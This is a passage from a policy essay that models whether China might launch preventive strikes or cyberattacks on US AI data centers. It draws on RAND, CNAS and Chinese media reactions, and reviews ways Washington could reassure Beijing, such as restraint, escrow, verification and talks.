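The rise in *C* is easier to justify. A missile strike on Fort Bliss would be an attack on an American military base, and any president would be under great pressure to retaliate. But a private site in Texas is also American soil, so doubling *C* may be too much. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* recommends that Washington announce it will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country, without naming the companies, and respond to the first test of that policy with decisive force. Federal land would then add little to the protection that private sites already had.

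A strong sign would change the answer. If Chinese intelligence learned that the US government had taken custody of the best models' weights, and this raised *q* to 0.34, a strike would be barely worthwhile by this calculation. But a Chinese leader who expected a strike to lead to nuclear war would put *C* far above 100 and still hold back.

The case for low-cost, deniable measures is more sensitive to small changes in belief. A covert cyberattack with a 20% chance of success and a cost of 15 isn't worthwhile at a *q* of 0.05 but barely is at 0.08, since the servers' location hardly affects the cost of hacking them. At 0.08, a milder economic measure with a 10% chance of success and a cost of 2 would still be the better choice, with a net gain of 6 compared with 1 for the cyberattack. So if the leases pushed China toward any preventive measure, it would probably be a mild economic one like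 this.

A war would change this calculation more than any lease would. If China and the United States were already fighting, over Taiwan for example, China would already have incurred most of *C*, and sites that supply the Army with computing power would be targets whether or not AGI was involved.

### What happens in games and models

In *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game about AI, teams usually play technology companies and governments such as China and the United States. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers say this worry has grown over time. They also found that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI in the game without stopping it, and made the world less stable.

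Unlike real leaders, the players know they're in a game about transformative AI, which removes most of the doubt in *q*. They also don't have to live with the war they start. The game is better evidence of what people may do once they believe in AGI than of whether Chinese leaders will come to believe in it.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the contest between the United States and China mathematically, starting with a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did.

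In a simple example with invented payoffs, two countries each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage each other. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by sabotaging whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 if its rival cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if its rival sabotages. Both therefore choose sabotage and end up with 1. The RAND paper finds the same pattern, in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the contest even less stable.

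The result depends on sabotage carrying little risk for the country that commits it. Suppose each act of sabotage also carried a risk of war that lowered that country's payoff by 2. Against a cooperative rival, sabotage would then yield 2 and cooperation 3. Against a hostile rival, sabotage would yield −1 and cooperation 0. Both countries would therefore cooperate. A large penalty seems more realistic for missile strikes on a nuclear power, while the original dilemma may better describe hacking.

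### The American proposal and China's reaction

The most explicit recent discussion of bombing data centers to prevent AGI is by an American, Jacob Stokes of CNAS, and is about Chinese data centers. In its summary of his August 27, 2026 report, *Superpowers and AGI*, CNAS recommends a simulated crisis and doesn't mention bombing. The report itself is more detailed, and Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* quotes Stokes as writing that the last option, missiles and bombs, "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk".

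Stokes wanted the government to study strikes, including strikes before China had AGI, but did not recommend carrying them out. He also cast doubt on the main reason for striking by arguing that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A country would first have to turn AGI into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and might fail.

Chinese media reacted quickly and angrily. Guancha.cn acknowledged that a think tank report isn't a government decision, but said that such open talk poisons the atmosphere and that technological competition is no reason to declare war. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It also warned that the global digital order would collapse once a country's supercomputers or power grids could be labeled a strategic threat. The editorial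 refers to a "preemptive strike", although the strikes Stokes discussed would be preventive.

Neither outlet suggested that China should prepare to do the same to the United States. Their language makes that a little harder for Beijing, which would have to explain why American data centers were different. Beijing could point to the Army's leases. A data center at Fort Bliss that supplies computing power to the Army is not purely civilian, so Global Times' argument for China's sites applies less well to it.

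The proposal could also do harm, because a Chinese planner who reads that Americans want to study such strikes has a reason to draw up matching plans, even if he had never thought of AGI as decisive. The proposal might affect Chinese thinking more than the leases do, because Beijing learns from it how some Americans would behave if they believed China was about to win.

### Ways to reassure a rival

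Washington could try to make an American lead less frightening. Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Patell and Guest focus on restraint, by which they mean convincing rivals that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival even if it could. They call such a use "trampling". They argue that restraint deserves to be compared with the other options, but don't claim it is the best.

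Promises of restraint are hard to believe for two reasons. The first is the commitment problem, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Penalties that would hurt the United States today may no longer do so once it is much stronger. The second is the type shift problem. Leaders and their aims change, so a rival that trusts the current president may still fear the next one.

Governments often prove their intentions through costly signals, but many of these fail here. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 to a peaceful United States. An aggressive one would gain the same 20, plus perhaps 500 from dominating its rivals later. It would accept any sacrifice that the peaceful one would, so making the sacrifice doesn't prove peaceful intent. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is Patell and Guest's, and it rules out using sacrifices that a country makes whatever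 it does later as signals.

A penalty that falls only on a country that breaks its promise works better. The simplest is the damage to America's reputation if a president broke a public pledge. But voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other governments might have no power left to do so. Patell and Guest think escrow is more likely to work. The United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its word. In the example, the deposit would have to be worth more than 500 for the threat of losing it to outweigh the gains from domination. No country has tried anything like this on that scale, and Congress would probably refuse.

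Another approach is to make AI systems unable to violate other countries' sovereignty. Developers could write respect for that sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave, and train the system to follow them. Mechanisms built into chips might also prevent certain dangerous capabilities, though their designers think the technology could take several years to develop.

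Patell and Guest raise serious objections to their own idea. Nobody can yet make an AI system refuse reliably, and someone with access to the weights can easily undo its training. A system that won't design weapons may still produce ordinary science that others turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. A method for making an AI's principles permanent could also make bad principles permanent.

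Verification may be the hardest part, because a rival would need to know both that America's declared AI systems are safe and that there are no secret ones. The federal sites could help with checking the declared systems, since the government, as landlord, could write inspections into the leases, much as Biden's revoked order required joint research on the models and evaluation of their risks. But inspectors at Fort Bliss would learn nothing about an undeclared data center elsewhere, and companies would object to letting foreigners near their models.

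Talks are easier and could start at once, since the two governments already have a dialogue on AI. Private assurances prove little because they are easy to give. But Patell and Guest think that repeated contact can still shift a rival's estimate of American intentions and show Washington whether the rival is considering preventive measures. Officials who keep talking about dominance in AI can also make Beijing more suspicious of those intentions.

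Some Americans will object that the United States shouldn't make concessions to an adversary. Patell and Guest answer that the concessions are meant to spare the United States a war, and that the country sometimes shaped its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory during the Cold War.

Reassuring Beijing looks less hopeless if its leaders have ordinary doubts. They may not be sure that AGI can bring dominance, that the United States is on course to get it, or that Washington would use it to destroy them. They may also expect to catch up, in which case a promise has to last only until then. Under those conditions, reassurance only has to keep *q* below the point where acting becomes worthwhile. For an attack on a guarded American base, that point is far above the level of *q* that the leases alone would produce.
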